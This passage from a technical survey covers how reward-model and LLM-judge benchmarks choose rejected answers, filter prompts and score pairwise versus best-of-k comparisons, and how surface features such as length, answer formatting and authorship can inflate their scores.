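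Evidence is mixed on whether pairs are harder when one model writes both answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, reports that pairs from one model with similar length and style were significantly harder than pairs from different models. Malik and colleagues found no clear difference in Factuality when they took all four answers from one model instead of several, and scores under the two arrangements correlated above 0.85. They did require the answers being compared in Precise Instruction Following to come from one model, because a fluent answer that breaks the rule might otherwise compete with a clumsy one that obeys it, making it unclear which was better.

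### When there is no answer key

PPE and JudgeBench reuse tests that come with answers. RewardBench 2 mostly uses questions from real users, which have no answer key. For its Math domain, Malik and colleagues had eight models, some of them specialized in mathematics, answer each prompt five times, and took the most common result as the reference. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then graded whether each answer matched the reference, since the same result might appear with different rounding or units. The researchers combined one matching answer with three that did not match.

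A majority vote can pick a wrong answer if most of the models make the same mistake. That answer would then be labeled as chosen, and a right one might be labeled as rejected. The grading model also made mistakes, so Malik and colleagues checked every Math item by hand, which may be one reason the domain has only 183 prompts.

Many prompts have no single result to vote on. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) collected answers of at least 200 tokens from more than 15 models. The answers included essays and replies to open questions. For these, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the answers. The researchers picked one answer at random as the chosen answer, along with three lower-scoring ones to serve as rejected answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than each. The weaknesses in the rejected answers are natural,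 but the labels are less certain than with a planted fault because they are the opinions of two language models.

### Which prompts survive

Dropping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong makes sense for best-of-N sampling, because the reward model's choice would not matter for those prompts. It makes less sense for reinforcement learning. A policy that always gets a question wrong still receives scores for its answers, and the differences between those scores affect training.

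The filter also decides how hard the benchmark is. Suppose a model answers a prompt 16 times and each answer is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of at least three wrong answers is

$$P(W \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{16}{j} q^j (1-q)^{16-j}$$

If the model is right 95% of the time, $q$ is 0.05. The chances of no, one and two wrong answers are 44.0%, 37.1% and 14.6%, which leaves a 4.3% chance of three or more. If the model is right 60% of the time, the chance of three or more is 98.2%. The table compares the chance of three or more wrong answers with the chance of getting enough answers for a pair.

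| Model's accuracy on the prompt | At least one right and one wrong | At least one right and three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 56% | 4% |
| 80% | 97% | 65% |
| 60% | over 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 56% | 56% |

For pairs, a prompt that the model nearly always gets right is as likely to be kept as one it nearly always gets wrong. For four-answer items, a prompt answered correctly 5% of the time is about 13 times as likely to be kept as one answered correctly 95% of the time. The four-answer format therefore favours prompts the model usually gets wrong, and its few right answers to those prompts are more likely to be right by luck.

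Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes the selection stronger. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are easy (99% correct) and 100 are hard (60% correct), the model's average accuracy is still about 95%. After 16 samples per prompt, about 98 of the hard prompts would have at least three wrong answers, while fewer than one of the easy prompts would. A benchmark built from these prompts would consist almost entirely of hard ones. It could not measure how a reward model handles occasional mistakes on easy prompts, even though a policy answering mostly easy prompts may make many such mistakes.

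### Finding errors in 2026

As models improve, more prompts move up the table and drop out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that frontier developers often no longer report results on MMLU and MATH-500, which are closely related to two of PPE's sources, because the strongest models do so well on them. Older items also become easier to judge. On JudgeBench, the best judge in the original paper got 80.9%, while *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists Kimi-K3 at 93.5%, Qwen 3.6-27B at 90.9% and Gemma-4-31B at 88.3%, though the two papers may have used different judge prompts and items. JudgeBench still separates some models, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 71.4% in *JudgeProfile*. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) still uses both JudgeBench and PPE to test reward models.

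Some builders still use the sampling method but draw on more models. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) collects answers to questions about videos from five models, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and pairs answers of similar length. It then has three people review the answers and drops an item if any of them finds that the reasoning conflicts with the final result. This review removes lucky guesses more directly than PPE's 10% limit but takes more human work.

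Requiring fewer wrong answers per prompt also makes more prompts usable. Huang and colleagues wanted three rejected answers for every chosen one, but found this too difficult for their mathematics problems and settled for 458 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. In the example above, requiring one wrong answer instead of three would raise the share of usable prompts from 4% to 56% for a model with 95% accuracy.

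Weaker models are another source of mistakes. For the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues included a model with half a billion parameters and one chosen for its low safety. Most of the rejected answers in Long-form RewardBench come from smaller models, while many of the chosen ones come from large proprietary models. These errors are natural, but a strong policy would not necessarily make them, so the original argument for natural errors applies less well here. PPE has the same problem for anyone training a policy in 2026, since its answers come from small models released in 2024.

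Harder tasks yield new mistakes from strong models, but these mistakes take more work to check. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests reward models on single actions by agents that use software tools. Some rejected actions are samples that differ from a reference solution, which may not be the only valid one. Three language models therefore judge whether the chosen action is strictly better. The benchmark keeps the pairs that all three accept and drops those that all three reject, and people check some of the split votes. The labels matched human judgement in 96 of 100 sampled cases. Errors in the answer key matter more as models make fewer real mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions in all six benchmarks its experts audited.

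Other benchmark builders have gone back to planting flaws, as *FormalRewardBench* does with its five strategies. *RankJudge* (2026) generates whole conversations from a prompt that specifies which turn should contain the flaw and what kind of flaw to include. A judge can then be scored on locating and classifying the flaw, whereas someone would first have to find a natural error before it could be used this way.

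*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) combines two sets of items that are hard for judges. The first has 245 items that at least one of the tested judges got wrong. This selection is circular because it guarantees some failures by the same judges the benchmark scores. The second set, of 139 items, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the judges' results. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote both answers in each pair to make the comparison harder.

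## The case for many-way comparison and the case for pairs

Benchmark builders also have to decide how many rejected answers to compare with each chosen one. RewardBench, LLMBar and JudgeBench use one, and RewardBench 2 mostly uses three. RewardMATH, a mathematics benchmark described in *AceMath* (2024), uses nine.

One reason to compare more than two answers is that guessing succeeds less often. Random scores pass half of all pairs but only 10% of ten-answer items. Malik and colleagues chose four answers partly because a low score for guessing leaves room for progress and makes it easier to tell a weak reward model from a random one. A larger set should also spread out strong models, whose scores bunch together near the top of a pair test. Larger sets are closer to best-of-N sampling too. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), whose benchmark *RMB* uses both formats, argue that a reward model's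 job is to reward high-quality answers, which is more than picking the better of two.

The first argument for pairs is that each needs only one correct judgement that a rejected answer is worse than the chosen one, while a four-answer item needs three. If each judgement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of four-answer items will contain at least one error. When one "rejected" answer is as good as the chosen one, even an ideal reward model can do no better than chance between them, however well it scores the other two.

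Pairs also don't require a single best answer. Someone who asks for a birthday poem might get five decent ones, and a builder can be confident that the second is better than the fourth without deciding which is best. This makes pairs plentiful. Zhou and colleagues had 14 language models answer about 3,200 prompts and GPT-4 grade the answers on a five-point scale. Any two answers to the same prompt could form a pair if their grades differed, and there were over 18,000 pairs even after excluding those with grades 2.5 or more points apart.

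The last argument is that pairs match Bradley-Terry training, so a pair test measures how well that training carries over to new prompts. But the Bradley-Terry formula has a standard extension to larger sets, in which the probability that a judge picks answer $y_1$ out of k is

$$P(y_1 \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Developers can therefore train reward models on larger sets of answers too. Zhou and colleagues note that Starling-RM-34B was trained on rankings of several answers, and it had the highest overall score on RMB among the reward models that return a number.

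### How the two scores are related

Suppose every prompt has one chosen answer and k−1 rejected ones. Let p be the average pairwise accuracy over all these comparisons, and $B_k$ the best-of-k accuracy. The chosen answer cannot beat all its rivals more often than it beats any one of them, so $B_k$ is at most p. A reward model fails a prompt only if the chosen answer loses at least one comparison, so the share of failed prompts is at most the average number of lost comparisons per prompt, $(k-1)(1-p)$. Together these give

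$$\max\big(0,\; 1-(k-1)(1-p)\big) \;\le\; B_k \;\le\; p$$

Ten prompts, each with one chosen answer and three rejected ones, give 30 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy gets three of them wrong. In best-of-4 scoring, a single mistake fails the whole prompt, so the model's accuracy is 90% if all three mistakes fall on the same prompt and 70% if they fall on three different prompts.

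Best-of-k accuracy is not generally $p^{k-1}$, because the comparisons all use the chosen answer's score and so are not independent. For p = 0.9 and four answers, that formula gives 0.9³, or 72.9%. For p = 0.5, it gives 12.5%, but if the four scores are random, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the true figure is 25%. The chosen answer beats its first rival with probability 1/2. If it does, its own score is probably high, so it beats the second with probability 2/3 and, if it wins again, the third with probability 3/4. The product of the three is 1/4.

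A better estimate has to allow for the chosen answer's score being part of every comparison. One simple way is to assume that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that chosen answers score d standard deviations higher on average:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad B_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z-d)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The integral multiplies the density of each possible score z for the chosen answer by the probability that all the rejected answers score lower. For p = 0.90, d is about 1.81 and $B_4$ is about 0.78. The table shows best-of-4 accuracy in percent.

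| Pairwise accuracy | Lowest possible | If comparisons were independent | With normal scores | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 34.3 | 47 | 70 |
| 80 | 40 | 51.2 | 61 | 80 |
| 90 | 70 | 72.9 | 78 | 90 |
| 95 | 85 | 85.7 | 88 | 95 |

Wang and colleagues' work on diffusion reward models allows a rough check of two ways to predict three-candidate accuracy from two-candidate accuracy. One assumes that the comparisons are independent, and the other that scores are normally distributed. On RMB's helpfulness prompts, accuracy was 80.0% with two candidates and 68.2% with three. The independence assumption predicts 64.0% for three, and the normal assumption predicts 68.7%. On the harmlessness prompts, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.5%, while the independence assumption predicts 55.5% and the normal assumption 61.3%. The normal estimates were off by about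 one point or less, and the independence estimates by about four and seven points.

### When most of the rejected answers are easy

The normal estimate assumes that all the rejected answers are equally hard to reject, which is often untrue. The earlier prompt about Test and one-day cricket had three rejected answers: the history of televised cricket, the sloppy fragment and the fluent answer with one false fact. If the chosen answer is compared with all three, a reward model that can judge topic and spelling but not facts about cricket will always score the first two below it. The model's choice between the chosen answer and the one with the false fact is then random, so it passes half the time.

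That 50% is what guessing gives, because the item has become a pair test. It could be mistaken for a sign that the reward model can judge answers about cricket, since it is twice the nominal chance level of 25%. More generally, if m of the k−1 rejected answers are obvious failures, a scorer that can only rule those out and guesses among the rest passes with probability 1/(k−m). With ten answers, eight of them obvious failures, it also passes 50% of the time, although nominal chance is 10%.

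Easy rejected answers distort average pairwise accuracy even more. The reward model in the example wins two comparisons every time and the third half the time, for an average of 83%. If it learned to spot the false fact 70% of the time, its best-of-4 accuracy would be 70%, the same as on the hard pair alone, but its average pairwise accuracy would be 90%. A model facing three equally hard rejected answers could have the same 90% average and pass about 78% of the items. Converting one score into the other therefore requires knowing how difficulty is distributed within each item. A builder can show this distribution by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of rejected answer.

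Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of adding bad answers to a comparison. GPT-5 rated four answers from similar models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg compared the ratings with existing reference scores. Excluding ties in either, the two agreed on the better answer in 67.6% of pairs. Adding a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer raised the figure to 88.2%, because GPT-5 ordered 98.2% of the new pairs correctly, though it was no better at telling the original four apart.

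Measures of selection can be inflated too. Landesberg's main one is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where Q is the average quality of the selected answers. Recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% when the unhelpful answers were included. A random choice sometimes lands on the bad answer, so a judge gets a lot of credit just for avoiding it.

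### More room, but also more noise

If scores are normally distributed, raising pairwise accuracy from 90% to 95% raises best-of-4 accuracy from 78% to 88%. The gap doubles, but random variation also grows. Suppose two reward models with these accuracies each score 500 prompts, with independent errors. With one pair per prompt, the gap between them is about 3.0 times its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). With best-of-4 scoring, the gap is about 4.3 times its standard error. Averaging the three pairwise results from the same four answers also gives a ratio of about 4.3.

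The extra answers do make the test more sensitive, but in this example, requiring the chosen answer to beat all three only makes the gap between the two models look wider. A builder with four good answers per prompt could score them as pairs and distinguish the models about as well.

The number of prompts also limits how finely a benchmark can separate models. For an accuracy a on n items, the standard error is

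$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

RewardBench 2 has 160 items in Precise Instruction Following. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 48%. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 13 scored between 35.0% and 46.3% in this domain, so the order of those 13 is weak evidence of which is better.

A score of 40% with four answers is still about 4.4 standard errors above chance. If the scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%, which on 160 pairs would be about 3.6 standard errors above chance. This supports the argument for a lower chance level, at least when the alternative is a single pair per prompt.

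More recent results show how much more room for improvement the harder format can leave. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judge models reusable written instructions for each domain, developed from 100 example cases. The instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3% to 86.8% on five domains of RewardBench 2, but only from 89.7% to 93.8% on RewardBench. Some of this difference must come from the items rather than the format, since RewardBench 2 has harder prompts and harder rejected answers as well as more rejected answers per prompt.

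The choice of format may matter less for ranking models. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two benchmarks across 17 reward models they had trained. Three of these models were very weak, which tends to raise a correlation, but it is still about 0.90 without them. The two benchmarks agreed less on models from other developers. These correlations compare whole benchmarks, so they don't isolate the effect of using four answers instead of two.

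### Scores that give partial credit

Best-of-k accuracy records only whether the chosen answer came first. Two simple alternatives use its exact position. One is the share of rejected answers that it beats. The other is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average over all prompts is the mean reciprocal rank, a common measure for search engines. For a four-answer item, the three scores are:

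| Position of the chosen answer | Best-of-4 | Share of rivals beaten | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average with random scores | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A puts the chosen answer first on 70% of prompts and last on the other 30%, while model B puts it first on 60% and second on 40%. A has higher best-of-4 accuracy (70% vs. 60%), but B has a higher share of rivals beaten (87% vs. 70%) and a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank (0.80 vs. 0.78). A would be the better choice for picking one answer from sets like these. B might be more useful in training, where the scores of all the answers matter, because it more often scores the chosen answer above a rejected one.

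The matrix score extends the share of rivals beaten to prompts with several chosen answers. With m chosen answers $c_i$ and n rejected answers $w_j$, it is

$$M = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,c_i) > r(x,w_j)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the chosen answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Chance is 50% for any number of answers. In the RM-Bench grid of Liu and colleagues, m and n are both 3. The score does not require one chosen answer to be best, but it keeps the weakness of average pairwise accuracy, since easy comparisons can hide failures on hard ones.

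RMB's many-way test is stricter. Zhou and colleagues pick a winner graded higher than at least two other answers, and the reward model must prefer the winner to every answer on its list of losers. A prompt can have several winners, each with its own list, so this format doesn't require a single best answer per prompt either.

The stricter test separates models that score about the same on pairs. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.1% of pairs and 29.9% of lists right, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B got 66.3% and 49.7%. The pairs and lists contain different comparisons, so the bounds above do not strictly apply. ArmoRM may have done better on lists because it gives each answer a single score, which makes its comparisons depend on one another, whereas Gemini judged each pair separately. But Mixtral-8x7B also judged each pair separately and got 67.1% and 49.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

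The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 also penalizes a strong preference among equally right answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and three reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Violet (right) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Model C fails the accuracy part because brown outscores violet. A and B pass it, since all their right answers outscore brown. The other part compares the gap between the lowest right answer and brown with the spread among the right answers. A passes because its gap is 1.3 points and its spread is 0.8. B has the same gap but a spread of 2.8, so it fails. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change these results, which matters because reward models use different scales.

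A best-of-4 item that set red against three wrong colors could not detect B's preference. The preference could still affect a policy in training, because rewarding one correct answer over another would push the policy towards less varied answers. Malik and colleagues want the reward for being correct to be larger than the reward for choosing between correct answers.

### Running the tests with language models as judges

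Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of instructions for general-purpose language models acting as judges. In one, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the others. They report the better result for each judge, which slightly favors judges over reward models, since a reward model gets only one result.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives a typical rating prompt, in which the judge must consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, write a short explanation and then give a score out of 10. With only ten possible scores, ties are common. Malik and colleagues give half a point if the chosen answer shares the top rating with one other answer, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if all four tie. These fractions are the average result of breaking the tie at random.

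A judge that rates both the correct cricket answer and the one with the false fact at 9, and the other two lower, therefore gets half a point. It gets the same half point whether it cannot distinguish those two answers or slightly prefers the correct one but has no rating between 9 and 10 to express that. A reward model can express a slight preference by scoring the correct answer 2.14 and the other 2.13, which earns the full point.

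Judges also leave much of the scale unused. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings cluster near the top and often tie. Ratings also vary between runs, and even the most consistent judges depart from their most common rating about a quarter of the time. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests judges on research-level mathematics, Qwen3-235B-A22B's ratings were heavily concentrated near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS models covered much of the range. For one analysis, the researchers averaged 64 ratings per answer from the GPT-OSS models. Averaging reduces ties because an average can fall between whole numbers, but it takes 64 times as many calls.

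The way ties are counted can greatly change a score. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so its ratings tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs that Landesberg tested. It agreed with the reference on 75.2% of the pairs without ties. Its score across all the pairs would be about 30% if every tie counted as a failure, 60% if ties received half credit, and 90% if every tie counted as a pass.

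Asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly, instead of rating them, cut ties to 3.9% and raised the half-credit score from 60.5% to 80.6%. The ratings had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one answer. The direct comparison picked an answer in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could tell most of these answers apart even though their ratings had tied.

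The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers need four ratings or six pairwise comparisons, and eight need eight ratings or 28 comparisons. When Landesberg ran best-of-4 selection, strictly accounting for the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

Picking one answer from a shuffled list takes a single call, and Yue and colleagues use this method for RewardBench 2. They leave out the Ties subset because a judge that returns one winner cannot show whether it treats the other right answers as equally good. For best-of-8 selection, they run a knockout, in which the winners of four comparisons meet in two more and then a final. This takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

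## Whether surface features reveal the rejected answer

If the rejected answers in a benchmark share a visible feature that the chosen ones lack, a reward model can score well without judging quality. Natural errors can come with such a feature, as is well documented for the 447 mathematics pairs in RewardBench, whose errors are all natural. Critics of induced errors suspect that planting a fault also creates one.

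### Two giveaways in RewardBench's mathematics pairs

People wrote the chosen solutions in these pairs, while the rejected ones came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. People tend to do small calculations without writing them down. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and machine-written ones 407.1. A rule that always picked the shorter solution would probably get most of the pairs right without doing any mathematics.

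Length is unlikely to fully explain why the best reward models score above 95% on these pairs, because reward models more often err in favour of longer answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that the solutions also differ in format. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a program that searched for the box command would get all 447 pairs right. One prompt asks for an angle of a triangle inscribed in a circle, given that one side is the diameter and another angle is 14°. The chosen solution works out 76° and boxes it, while the rejected one asserts that the angle must be 90° and writes "90" under the heading.

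Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, so that the wrong answers had the boxes. The mathematics stayed the same, but accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. In the worst case, at least 22 of every 100 verdicts depended on the format. A reward model that used only the format would have dropped below 5%, so something else also affected the scores. That could have been length rather than the mathematics, because the answers still differed in length.

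### RewardMATH: one right solution against nine wrong ones

Kim and colleagues had already introduced RewardMATH, a replacement for these pairs, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). They objected to the difference in style and to judging a reward model on a single comparison per problem.

RewardMATH and the RewardBench pairs both take their problems from MATH500. GPT-4 rewrote the human solution to each problem, so the chosen answer now reads like a machine's. Several models supplied nine wrong solutions per problem. A reward model passes only if it scores the rewritten solution above all nine. Random scores would pass 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank.

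*AceMath* reports that most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, compared with over 95% on the RewardBench pairs. The ranking of the models also changed. Kim and colleagues' project page gives the example of Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model that ranked near the top on RewardBench. On RewardMATH it scored lower than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. The best model on RewardMATH was Internlm2-7b-reward.

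Language-model judges did even worse. On RewardBench, GPT-4 and the much smaller Prometheus-2-7B had both seemed usable. On RewardMATH, most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating. Guessing would score higher than zero, so these results partly reflect how RewardMATH counts ties. Under RewardBench 2's rule, a judge that rated all ten solutions equally would get 10%.

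Part of a reward model's drop from 95% to 30% would come from the format alone, because the chosen answer must outscore nine rejected answers instead of one. A model that still won 95% of its individual comparisons would pass about 77% of the problems, assuming normally distributed scores, and at least 55% without that assumption.

The rest of the drop must come from solutions that are harder to tell apart. If scores are normally distributed, a reward model that passes 30% of the problems wins about 73% of the comparisons.

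RewardMATH changed the chosen and the rejected solutions together, so its scores do not show which change mattered more. The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues varies them separately. In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote every chosen solution, while a range of models wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model that prefers GPT-4's style would score higher. The low scores suggest that few reward models gained much from this.

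Some evidence suggests that doing well on RewardMATH takes mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between scores on RewardMATH and scores on MATH, a test of problem solving, across eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.30 to 0.97. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, which would produce some correlation even if judging a solution did not depend on the ability to find one.

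### Whether planted errors are easier to spot

Malik and colleagues tried three versions of the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, one with natural errors, one with errors that models were instructed to make, and one with a mixture. The version with natural errors was the hardest. RewardMATH does not compare the two kinds of error.

This could have two causes. Answers written under the instruction might share a stylistic habit, which would be an artifact. Or the instructed errors might be more blatant, like the "bat-smacking bonus" in the cricket item, in which case the reward model is still detecting factual errors, only easier ones. Comparing average scores can't distinguish between these causes. Either way, a Factuality score from induced errors will tend to overstate how well a reward model detects a policy's real mistakes.

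Inflated scores matter less if reward models stay in the same order. Malik and colleagues report a correlation above 0.85 between items from one model and items from several. This figure may also cover natural versus induced errors, but their wording is unclear. If it does, induced errors would reorder models only moderately. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.85 means that two randomly chosen models would swap places about 18% of the time, mostly when their scores were close. Either kind of error could then be used to rule out weak reward models, but there would be less reason to trust induced errors when choosing among the top three.

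The correlation also comes from only one domain and one way of inducing errors. In *FormalRewardBench*, two judges swapped ranks between one type of planted fault and another.

### Comparing the domains of RewardBench 2

All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list did better on Focus than on Precise Instruction Following, two other domains of RewardBench 2. The errors are induced in Focus and natural in Precise Instruction Following, so this seems at first to support the view that planted errors are easy. The last column gives the models' median score.

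| Domain | Origin of the rejected answers | Top model (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | Natural | 66.3 | 45.0 |
| Math | Natural | 77.6 | 70.5 |
| Factuality | Both | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Safety | Both | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Ties | Induced | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Focus | Induced | 98.4 | 94.2 |

However, the domains test different skills. A prompt in Precise Instruction Following might require every sentence to end with an emoji, and language models may be poor at checking such rules regardless of how the violation arose. In Focus, a reward model only has to detect that an essay is off topic. Factuality and Safety both mix natural and induced errors, yet their medians are 16 points apart, so the subject alone can make a large difference. Ties also has its own scoring rule.

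Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It had the highest Math score of the 21 judges, 89.8%, but the lowest Focus score, so induced errors are not easier for every judge to detect.

Training data has a large effect on Focus. Replacing the Tulu preference data with Skywork's raised Focus by 22 points for reward models built on Tulu 8B SFT, as described earlier, and by 7 to 17 points for those built on the four other starting models of similar size. Factuality fell in all five cases, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. A larger model did not have the same effect. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Tulu data scored 79.6% on Factuality, better than the 8-billion-parameter one, but only 63.2% on Focus.

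Malik and colleagues did not test what in the Skywork data raises the Focus score. The collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets, while Tulu's has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. Replacing one with the other changes the prompts, answers and labels, so the reward models may have become better at judging relevance or may have learned some feature that off-topic answers happen to share.

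### When the author gives the answer away

A reward model may also favour text from a particular source. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the writing of the language model they were built from. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models built on different language models rank them. If reward models built on Llama rank Llama's answers higher than reward models built on Qwen do, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference, because both groups rank the same answers. A high rank for Llama's answers alone would not show favouritism, since some of the eight models probably wrote better answers than others.

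Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu showed a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from the model they were built on. This preference persisted when the reward models were grouped by training data. Training data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu collection, which includes answers by a Tulu model, gave Tulu's answers higher scores. A benchmark that took its chosen answers from Llama and its rejected ones from Qwen would therefore give a small advantage to reward models built on Llama. RewardBench 2 reduces this problem by taking answers from 20 models.

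The effect can be much larger when a reward model learns from pairs whose chosen answers all come from one source and whose rejected answers all come from another. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, study reward models that score text about images. They leave a vision-language model unchanged and train only a small scoring layer, or head, on its internal states. In a side experiment, people wrote the chosen captions and a language model wrote the rejected ones for the same images.

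The resulting head got 36.0% of pairs right on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human authors from machines, which misled it on a benchmark where models wrote both answers. They also had it pick the best of 16 machine-written captions in four tests. In all four, its picks mentioned objects missing from the image more often than random picks did, by 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. When Li and colleagues used the model's own captions as chosen answers and damaged copies of them as rejected ones, the head scored 68.9%. Chosen and rejected answers then had the same author, so the head could not use authorship to tell them apart.

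### Testing without the prompt

Researchers working on language inference met a similar problem years earlier. In that task, a model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer. In 2018, two groups that Wu and colleagues cite, led by Gururangan and by Poliak, trained classifiers to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone, and these did much better than chance. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as using words like "not" more often in contradictions.

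A builder can run the same kind of test on a reward-model benchmark by removing the prompt, or replacing it with an unrelated one, and rescoring the answers. In the Focus item about the atomic bomb, all four answers are competent essays about the bomb or its consequences. Without the question, there is no reason to prefer the essay on the arguments for and against using the bomb. Across many such items, accuracy should fall to about 25%. A score of 60% would mean that the chosen answers stood out in some way other than relevance.

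The test is less useful for facts and mathematics. The claim that each team bats at least four times in a cricket Test match is false whatever the question was, and so is the claim that 80° is greater than 90°. A reward model can correctly reject both without seeing a prompt, so a high score in these areas does not indicate an artifact.

If a reward model scores poorly on a benchmark when the prompts are left blank, surface features may still reveal the rejected answers. Reward models are trained on answers that follow a prompt, so a blank prompt may make their scores erratic. A stricter test is to train a small classifier on the answers alone, as is done in natural language inference, and evaluate it on items it has not seen.

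A related test checks whether a reward model uses the prompt at all. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) audits three open models that score mathematical solutions step by step, two from Skywork and one from Qwen. Their scores should drop substantially when a solution is paired with the wrong prompt or contains invented steps, but stay the same when a correct solution is reworded. In this audit, rewording barely changed the scores, but the models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. Stability under rewording is not enough, because a model that gave every solution the same score would also be stable.

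### Testing length alone

Another quick check is to measure how often a rule that uses only length picks the correct answer. The builder should test the rule in both directions, since a low score for preferring the longer answer means a high score for preferring the shorter one, as in PPE's programming pairs. Average lengths are less informative, because a few very long answers can make the averages differ even if the shorter answer is right only half the time.

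Li and colleagues give an example in which length changed the order of two reward models on the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, which they call a length artifact. Their head built on a 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8% of the category right, while the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. In repeated runs, the smaller head's scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.57), and the larger head's scores rose (0.44).

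Over the whole benchmark, the smaller head led by 70.8% to 65.9%. Li and colleagues then excluded the visual questions, on which the two heads barely differed, and the safety category, which rewarded short answers. On the remaining questions, the larger head led by 65.8% to 60.2%, so the safety category alone had put the wrong model first.

### Rewriting the answers

The format swap in the mathematics pairs is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues made by altering RewardBench's items in ways that should not affect which answer is better. If $(x, y_c, y_r)$ is the original prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and a tilde marks the altered version, a robust reward model should satisfy

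$$\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] = \mathbf{1}\big[r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r)\big]$$

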